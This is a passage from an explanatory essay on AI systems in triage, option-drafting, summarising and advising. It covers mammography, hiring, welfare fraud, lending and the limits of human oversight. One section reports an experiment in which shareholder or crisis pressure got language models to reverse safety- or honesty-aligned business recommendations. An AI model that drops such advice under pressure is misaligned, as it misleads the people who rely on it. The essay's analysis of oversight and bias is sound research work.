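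The trial can't isolate the effect of routing, because the AI group also differed from the other group in other ways. For examinations scored 8 to 10, the software marked suspicious areas on the image, and radiologists saw these marks after a first reading without them. Radiologists also knew the risk score of every examination and had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false. Removing the second reader from nine in ten examinations is unlikely to increase cancer detection by itself. The marks, scores and instructions probably account for most of the increase, and they may have offset cancers that routing alone would have missed. A trial with four groups (routing only, marks only, both, and neither) could separate the effects of routing and marks.

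The radiologists who read alone were also well qualified. They needed more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 of the 16 in the interim analysis read at least 5,000 examinations a year. A bank that gives 700 applications a four-minute check can't assume its results will be as good.

### Gathering information: an experiment with job interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested a system that gathers information but leaves decisions to people. They worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service workers in the Philippines, and randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed 40,103 applicants, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two.

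The voice agent told applicants that it was an AI. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants in the group | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
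| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% higher one-month retention than human interviews. Of the recruiters surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI interviews would be worse. Recruiters kept full authority over hiring, but having AI conduct the interviews led them to make about 10 more offers per 1,000 applicants.

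One explanation is that the agent collected better information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters' interviews, and half of its interviews covered at least ten, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. In their 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel emphasise consistency. When many recruiters interview in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' files come from differences between interviewers, and the agent reduces these. They also report no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

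Technical problems affected 7% of the agent's interviews, and in another 5% the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. A smooth conversation can also mislead whoever reviews it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent AI interview can still ask irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job.

Recruiters seem to have treated the AI interviews with some caution. They scored these interviews slightly higher than their own (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3), but relied less on the scores and more on the language test when deciding on offers. The link between interview score and offer was 29% to 52% weaker for AI interviews, depending on what else the analysis accounted for. Reviewing also took longer. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and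 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took three days longer with the agent, even though it could interview people sooner.

Some of the effect in the experiment could come from having different people interview and judge. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, whereas the AI interviews were judged by a recruiter who had not been part of the conversation. The company might get that part of the effect by having recruiters judge each other's interviews. A further group with that arrangement would have tested this.

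Lower standards are a less likely explanation for the additional offers. If recruiters had let weaker applicants through, we would expect more new hires to leave, but 60% of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview were still employed a month after starting, compared with 57% after a human interview. A month is a short time to judge by, though. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company, which had no part in the analysis.

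An algorithm also scored remote applicants by how much detail they gave in their first online form, and the company rejected those below a threshold before assigning anyone to an interviewer. The experiment can't show whether any of the rejected applicants were good candidates.

### Choosing whom to investigate

Applicants for loans and jobs want to get past the filter, but in checks for fraud or error, the software burdens the people it selects, even if an investigator later clears them.

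Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to take over from city staff the job of selecting welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 inputs to calculate a risk score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The model couldn't reject anyone, but its score determined who was investigated.

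The city had trained the model on past investigations, so the model could have learned the habits of the staff who chose which cases to investigate. The city then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged.

Whether a model counts as biased depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

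| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, since a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. When the groups really differ in how many applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all these measures at once. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This seems reasonable for a system whose main harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

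Developers then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap between nationalities almost disappeared in tests. But it reappeared in reverse in a live pilot from June to August 2023, when Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The pilot led to more investigations with about the same success rate, although the city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher success rate. The city shelved the system that November.

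Britain's Department for Work and Pensions said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a model that helps to select benefit claims for "targeted case reviews". Both can be true, since a review isn't formally a fraud investigation and staff decide what follows from it. The distinction may not matter much to the claimant. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five people reviewed were being paid correctly.

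### Finding a filter's mistakes

When a system filters cases, its mistakes go unnoticed among the cases that nobody reviews. At the bank, the officer will notice some of the bad applications that the software passes to her, but nobody will notice the good ones it rejects. In Amsterdam, an investigator could discover that the model had wrongly flagged an application, but nobody would look into an incorrect one that it had passed. Complaints don't make up for this lack of review, because people who benefit from an error have no reason to complain and rejected applicants may not know that software was involved.

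The most direct check is a *random audit*, in which people fully examine a random sample of the cases that the filter removed. The bank's filter rejects 440 applications a week. The bank could mix a random 44 of these into the officer's normal queue without telling her which they are, because she might judge them more harshly if she knew. If 12 of the 44 seem creditworthy, the filter is probably rejecting about 120 creditworthy applicants a week.

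A sample of 44 is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 180. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to about 100 to 140. The bank should also draw extra files from small groups such as the self-employed, since a general sample might contain only a few. The audit still depends on the officer's judgement, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

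Similar checks work for the other early positions. To test the routing, the bank can fully read a random share of the quick-check applications and count how often the decision changes. To test the gathering of information, it can ask a random group of applicants whether anything important is missing from their file. If asked, the electrician might mention the hospital letter that explains the missed payments.

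Random audits work poorly when errors are rare. With fewer than two interval cancers per 1,000 women, radiologists would have to re-read thousands of cleared mammograms to find a few mistakes. Screening programmes can instead wait for the cancers to appear and then re-read those women's earlier mammograms. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists do this for 429 women with interval cancers and judge whether the cancer had already been visible. According to the interim MASAI report, studies of this kind have found highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of the earlier mammograms.

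Another option is to check the cases where mistakes are most likely. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers randomly offered an MRI scan to some of the women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. This approach finds more cancers per scan than a random sample would. But it can't show how many cancers there are among the other 93%, so it doesn't replace a random audit for measuring the filter's total error.

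An organisation also needs something to compare a new filter with. During Amsterdam's pilot, the model replaced the staff's screening, so the city could no longer tell whether staff would have done better. It could have left a random fifth of the applications with staff for comparison. Random audits would also have shown how many incorrect applications the model missed, although in welfare they mean investigating people who have given no cause for suspicion. Before the pilot, the city had limited that harm by having experts re-examine old applications without holding anything they found against the applicants.

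## What changes when the system writes the options or the summary?

Writing the list of options is a form of agenda-setting, because it limits the possible outcomes before anyone chooses. A summary can have a similar effect by determining which facts the decision-maker sees first, or at all.

### A free choice from an incomplete list

Suppose the branch manager at the hypothetical bank handles the electrician's application while the officer is on leave. Software drafts three options, and the manager may pick any of them. A six-year loan isn't among them, because the software's developers only included loans of up to three years. The profits below are invented and allow for the chance that the electrician won't repay.

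| Terms | Expected profit | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| £8,000 over two years | £300 | Yes |
| £12,000 with a guarantor | £500 | Yes |
| Refusal | £0 | Yes |
| £20,000 over six years | £900 | No |

The manager compares the three listed options carefully and picks the £12,000 loan, which is the best of them. The bank still earns £400 less than it could have, and the electrician gets £8,000 less than he asked for. The loss from any choice has two parts:

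loss = (best possible − best on the list) + (best on the list − chosen).

Here the whole £400 loss came from the list and none from her choice, so a reviewer who checks only how well she chose from the list would find nothing wrong. If she had picked the £8,000 loan, the loss would have been £600, but only £200 of it would have come from her choice. More time or training can reduce the loss from her choice, but not the loss from the list unless it leads her to look beyond it.

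The £400 may not be due to the software. If she would have offered £12,000 anyway, the list changed nothing. It might even have helped, by reminding her of the guarantor loan when she would otherwise have refused. To find out, the bank could ask managers to write down their own terms for a random sample of applications before seeing the list.

A system can also describe the same loan as having "a 14% risk of non-payment" or "an 86% chance of full repayment". *Behavioural feasible set* cites older research showing that framing and default settings can steer decisions even when the content stays the same.

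### Who proposes and who selects

Some teams already let AI write most of the options. Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe in *Atria Dawn* how people and AI agents worked together to develop an AI model of the same name for research and engineering. They analysed 769 task records from 56 people on the project, including reports of who had proposed an option and who had selected it.

Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of all decisions about methods or parameters, and AI did in 9.2%. In 55.4% of all these decisions, AI proposed the option and a human selected it. The report gives AI's share of proposals as 55.4% in one place and 64.6% in another. The higher figure seems to include the 9.2% of decisions in which AI both proposed and chose the option.

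People kept more control over goals. AI proposed 16.9% of goals and changes of scope, and humans made the final choice in 93.4% of these decisions. Most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already set.

The participants described their own work, and the model's developers analysed the answers. The list of contributors has more than 100 names, so many participants are probably on it. The developers of an AI agent have an interest in showing that it is productive, and people generally like to think they made the important decisions themselves.

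Self-reports can show who people believe made a choice, but not whether a better method was missing from the options. These categories also don't distinguish choosing among five proposals from accepting the only one. People may also fail to report choices they never noticed. Many of the researchers let agents run without asking for permission. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between 7 August and 4 September 2026. Some of those actions probably involved small, unrecorded decisions about methods.

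Guo and colleagues worry that people could end up as reviewers who can only say yes. The agents' logs could help test whether this happens, if they record how many options an agent offered and how often the researcher rejected them all.

### Which recommendations will a model give?

An AI system may favour some options because of how its vendor trained it. Vendors usually train a general language model further towards goals such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. A company that buys the model can change its instructions but usually can't undo this training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements gives that name to the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce under these constraints.

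Suppose a model recommends option B with probability p₀ when the question is neutral. To make it favour option A, a manager has to push that probability below one half. Park measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The minimum needed is

κ = ½ ln[1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀))].

The shift needed to reverse the model's default recommendation, κ, is 0.51 when p₀ is 0.90 and 1.61 when p₀ is 0.99, so a strong default is much harder to reverse. In Park's theory, the vendor's training limits how far the model can move in each situation. If κ is above that limit, no instruction from the manager will reverse the recommendation. Nobody outside the vendor can observe the limit, so Park tested whether particular instructions were enough to reverse it.

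The experiment used 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and monitor it, and option B is to stop and find the source. Option B always fitted the usual aims of alignment, while option A served a legitimate business interest. Park asked each question neutrally and then with one of three added pressures: demands from shareholders, a financial crisis, or competitors who had already chosen A. Each model answered every version 50 times. A reversal means that a model favoured B when asked neutrally but chose A more than half the time under pressure.

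| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed its recommendation on any question about physical safety or honesty. The two differed more on other questions. One dilemma concerned a credit model that predicts well but underweights applicants from regions where finance has been hard to get. GPT and Claude both recommended adjusting it when the question was neutral. When the question was set in a financial crisis, GPT recommended leaving it unchanged in 86% of answers, while Claude always recommended the adjustment. A bank's choice of vendor could therefore affect the advice its managers get about lending.

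The reversal rates overstate the difference between the two Llama versions. In the dilemmas where each version initially favoured B, pressure lowered the average share of B answers by 15 percentage points in the unaligned version (from 58% to 43%) and by 10 points in the aligned version (from 92% to 82%). The unaligned version reversed more often largely because it started close to an even split, where a small shift is enough to change the majority answer. Near-even answers from a small model may also reflect indecision more than a wide range of considered advice.

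The experiment also doesn't show that a manager could never get option A. The models had to answer with a single letter, the aligned option was always B, and each pressure was only a line or two long. A real manager could explain her reasons or ask for the best case for A. Park used small models, including two commercial ones from 2025, and larger ones may respond differently. The question also listed both options, so a manager could have chosen A whatever the model recommended. If the system had written the list itself, it might have left A out, but Park didn't test this.

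Some rigidity is useful, since a factory manager may want an adviser that still recommends stopping production when shareholders complain. But Park's second experiment suggests that alignment doesn't make a model neutral between interests. The two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Shareholders came first in 69% of rankings before alignment and 28% after, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. The overall inequality between the groups hardly changed.

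Park recommends that organisations test a model on their own kinds of decisions before giving it authority, and repeat the tests when the vendor updates it. The bank could also have a second vendor's model draft options for the same applications. This would probably catch some omissions, although Guo and colleagues warn that AI agents can miss the same things.

### When people read the summary first

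In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position of an AI summary changes its effect. They recruited 278 people in the United States through an online platform and asked them to judge four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags. Participants saw the seller's description first, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. After each stage, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

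The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, and chose positive or negative sets of reviews, so the two sources sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. They mainly measured how far a person's rating moved in the direction of what that person had just read.

On average, the summaries moved people's attitudes by 0.64 points and their intention to buy by 0.61. Position made a large difference. The table shows the shifts in attitude for someone with an average earlier rating, calculated from the statistical model's coefficients.

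| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |

Across both sources, attitude shifted 0.25 points more and intention to buy 0.22 points more when the summary came first. Most of this difference came from the summaries, since the reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the sources conflicted, the reviews' influence on attitude rose by 0.67 points and the summaries' by only 0.08.

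Wang and colleagues interpret the result as anchoring, in which a first impression limits how far people later adjust their judgements. The summary may instead add little once people have read the reviews. The analysis measures how much each source changed people's judgements, not their final judgements, so it doesn't directly show how much of the summary's effect remained after people read the reviews.

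Participants seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27–28%. Helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same, but the gap suggests that the bank shouldn't rely on officers' judgement of how much a summary affects them.

A shopper judging rubbish bags for an imaginary friend has less at stake than a loan officer, and the edited summaries were more one-sided than most real ones. The result is still a good reason to test the bank's screen. An officer who first reads "two missed payments" may view the rest of the electrician's file differently from one who first reads about his steady income.

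Everyone in the experiment saw the reviews, whereas an officer with four minutes may stop after the summary. Wang and colleagues cite research by the Pew Research Center in which Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. The bank could show the file before the summary, but it would lose much of the time the summary was meant to save. Linking each claim in the summary to its source, which the researchers also suggest for online shops, would take less of the officer's time. Links wouldn't reveal a fact that the summary left out, such as the illness behind the missed payments.

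### When a shorter list helps

A restricted list can also improve decisions by removing bad options. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people who gave 194,407 answers about what was in a picture. For each picture, the system offered a set of possible labels. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could also give another answer, even though the strict version made it impossible to answer correctly when the right label was missing.

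The system builds its sets by *conformal prediction*. It scores every possible label and keeps those above a cut-off, which the designers set using pictures with known answers. They can choose how often the set should contain the right label, but a higher rate requires longer sets, which make the person's task harder. Accuracy in the strict version is

share of sets with the right answer × share of those where the person picks it.

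Suppose someone is right 80% of the time when she works alone, and picks the right answer 90% of the time when it is among the options a system gives her. If the system includes the right answer 96% of the time, her accuracy rises to 86.4%. If the system includes it only 85% of the time, her accuracy falls to 76.5%, and she would do better without the system.

Letting people choose an answer outside the system's set should help in some cases where the set omits the right answer. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that people allowed to do this found a right answer missing from the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was in it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that people who must choose from the set don't need to be good at judging when to follow the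 system.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a series of connected choices. In their game, 1,600 people tried to stop a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles by putting out one burning tile at a time. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the system let the player choose only tiles that scored close enough to the best.

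A setting called ε, from 0 to 1, determined how close a burning tile had to come to the agent's top-rated tile for the player to be allowed to choose it. At 1 the player could choose any burning tile, while near 0 the top-rated tile was almost always the only choice. The researchers tried many values and developed a search method that tests the middle of each range, drops the ranges that do badly and divides the others in half. Results were best with ε at around 0.1.

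At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. The game's reward falls with every tile that catches fire, so if unaided players lost 100 tiles over several games, these percentages imply that the agent would lose about 72 and players with the restricted list about 70. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent, and the players' choices added a little.

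In both experiments, the researchers knew every possible answer or action and could measure the results, so they could adjust the list until people did better. The bank has no complete list of possible loan terms, and if it doesn't offer a six-year loan, it never learns how one would have turned out. Straitouri and colleagues also caution that they tested only one toy game, and that their method works only for separate actions, not for continuous quantities. The size of a loan is continuous unless the bank limits it to fixed amounts.

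The officer may also have information that the software lacks, for example from phoning the electrician. The bank could use a strict list for standard loans, where it has plenty of past results, and let officers add their own terms for unusual applicants. If they almost never do, the bank should check whether the list is complete or whether four minutes is too short to think of anything else.

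## How far does a recommendation move the person who decides?

A loan officer who sees an AI system recommend refusing a loan may rely on that advice too much or too little, and experiments find many cases of both errors. Together, they can make a person with an AI adviser less accurate than the AI alone.

### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The researchers looked for *complementarity*, which they call synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

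They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. A positive g means people with AI did better than whatever they were compared with.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
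| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

An organisation that only compares its staff with and without the AI would see the gain in the first row and miss the loss in the second. In decision tasks people choose from a fixed set of answers, as the bank's officers do when they approve or refuse, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

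Two tasks from one set of experiments show how a person can spoil good advice or improve it. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. In both tasks,

accuracy together − accuracy of the AI = good overrides − bad overrides,

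with overrides counted as a share of all cases. In 1,000 hotel reviews, bad overrides outnumbered good ones by 40. In 1,000 bird pictures, good overrides outnumbered bad ones by 170, which means people corrected at least 170 of the AI's 270 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the two tasks, though the analysis can't confirm it.

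The average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace because the results varied greatly between experiments. All of the experiments also took place in laboratories or online, and in most of them the system made the recommendations.

The AI in these experiments was mostly not generative, so the same team looked at newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 171 results in 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. The agents may have misread some papers, and in the final check the researchers reviewed only 30 papers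 at each stage. Still, the earlier experiments showed the same pattern, and the two sets of studies are almost entirely separate, so better AI doesn't seem to remove the problem by itself.

### Learning when to trust the advice

People can hardly learn to recognise an adviser's mistakes if nobody tells them the right answer. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that experimenters had told participants how cases turned out in only 10. A typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

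The reanalysis, which first appeared in 2025, compares results with and without such feedback, again measured against the better of person or AI alone.

| | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

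The difference between experiments with and without feedback is largest when the AI also explained its answers. An explanation may sound equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to trust. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

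A bank would find this remedy hard to apply. If the officer approves the electrician's loan, she may wait years to learn whether he repays it, and if she refuses him, she never learns whether he would have. Researchers call such missing outcomes *selective labels*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The bank could still give officers practice on old loans with known outcomes, but these would include only applicants it had approved.

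### Biased recommendations in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct an AI that favours candidates of one race. They recruited participants online in the United States and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 of them. They simulated the AI, which let them choose the direction and strength of its bias. They based the moderate level of bias on how real language models had ranked similar CVs.

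In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and was included partly to test attention. An attentive participant therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

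The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
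| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them almost exactly. Participants resisted the most extreme bias a little but still followed it about 90% of the time. For low-paid jobs, the two severe biases moved the chance to 85% and 14%.

The researchers dropped the 15% of rounds in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate, so inattention doesn't fully explain the result. But the other candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one, and someone with no preference might reasonably let it break the tie. The experiment doesn't show whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate on the AI's recommendation. An organisation that often chooses between similarly qualified candidates could end up with a large racial gap, even if each choice looks defensible.

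Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor became much less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. In Wilson and colleagues' exploratory analysis, hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

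### Radiologists who underuse a better AI

Highly trained people can also get too little from good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

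Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists', because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The predictions made the estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. They also improved the estimates of radiologists who were unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that nothing was wrong. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average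 error by 4%, so they could use additional information in general.

An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with more information. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how people update their beliefs, using odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

log(final odds) = b × log(evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from one's own information).

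The evidence from the AI is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner gives both terms full weight (b = d = 1) and counts only what the AI adds to her own information. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information and treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

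Suppose the bank's officer has read the electrician's file and puts the risk of non-payment at 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. Taken alone, the model's output would triple those odds. But most of the evidence behind that output comes from the two missed payments, which she has already taken into account, so it should raise the odds by only a fifth.

| What the officer does with the model's output | Her final estimate of the risk |
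|---|---|
| Ignores it | 25% |
| Counts only what is new | 29% |
| Counts the missed payments twice, but gives the model half weight (b = 0.5) | 37% |
| Counts the missed payments twice and gives the model full weight | 50% |

In the third row, the officer gives the model too little weight and still moves too far towards it. Telling her to trust the model more would take her to 50%, further from the right answer. If her only mistake were giving the model too little weight, she would move in the right direction but not far enough, and the model's output could only help her.

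Telling people about the model may not be enough to stop them from counting the same evidence twice. The radiologists knew that the AI had used only the X-ray, and they had studied 50 examples of its output before starting. Until training corrects these errors, the researchers would send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, but not both. Their AI dates from 2019 and newer ones may be more accurate, but that alone wouldn't prevent double counting.

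### A classifier that gets worse

In the hiring and radiology experiments, the quality of the AI stayed the same within each condition. But systems in use can get worse, for example when a software update goes wrong or a bank starts to attract a different kind of applicant. *Challenges for human oversight*, a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether physicians would notice if an AI system got worse.

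*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

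If a reliability of 0% means that the AI was wrong every time, the physicians must have rejected its answer in at least 58% of the final cases. Yet most of them didn't report that anything was wrong with it. An organisation that relies on staff to report a faulty system could wait a long time for a report, even while those staff override many of the system's mistakes.

Making one group form their own view before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last stage, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Designers often propose this step because a person who has already committed to an answer should in theory be harder to sway.

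Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that seems to conflict with the result for heart sounds. Physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, and physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. Deferring less should help when the AI is always wrong, so the result for heart sounds is puzzling.

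The design of the final stage may partly explain the gap. The researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, so judging first may have committed some of them to a misleading impression. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since two equal groups would have had only 24 people each. I hesitate to conclude from this that judging first does harm, but it clearly isn't a reliable safeguard.

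The study covered one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do. Neely doubts that a credit officer who approves an agent's output 50 times a day would do better, and suggests testing reviewers with known errors. The bank could do this by occasionally showing officers a wrong recommendation on an old file and counting how many notice. It should tell them about the tests in advance and make sure no test decision reaches a customer.

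### Judges and child-welfare workers

Studies of systems in use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but researchers have less control over who sees which recommendation. Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) examines bail in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without money bail the recommended default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could still depart from the recommendation. The paper compares cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common in borderline cases, separately from any effect of the information in the risk score.

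Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges were more likely to override the recommended lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Unlike the bias in the hiring experiment, this disparity came from people overriding a recommendation. A bank that checks only its model for discrimination would miss a disparity that its officers' overrides create.

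Overrides can also add information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), also using bail decisions. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to striking events.

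An average would hide this difference. If the bank banned overrides, it would lose the contribution of its best officers, but encouraging everyone to override would probably lead to more bad decisions. The bank could measure officers individually, but each would need many overrides with known outcomes before anyone could distinguish skill from luck.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a more encouraging example. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The workers were paying attention to the tool, since their decisions had changed after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

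The workers heard the allegations themselves, while the score was based on administrative records, so they had separate information to check it against. An officer who sees only the data the model used would find it harder to spot a wrong estimate. However, the finding that workers followed wrong scores less often doesn't mean they caught most of them.

### Why people follow too much or too little

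Overconfidence in their own judgement would explain why people reject good advice. The radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and seeing its predictions did the most harm to those who were already confident that there was no abnormality. Most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm would have done better to follow it. But overconfidence can't be the only cause, because the participants in the hiring experiment followed the AI closely.

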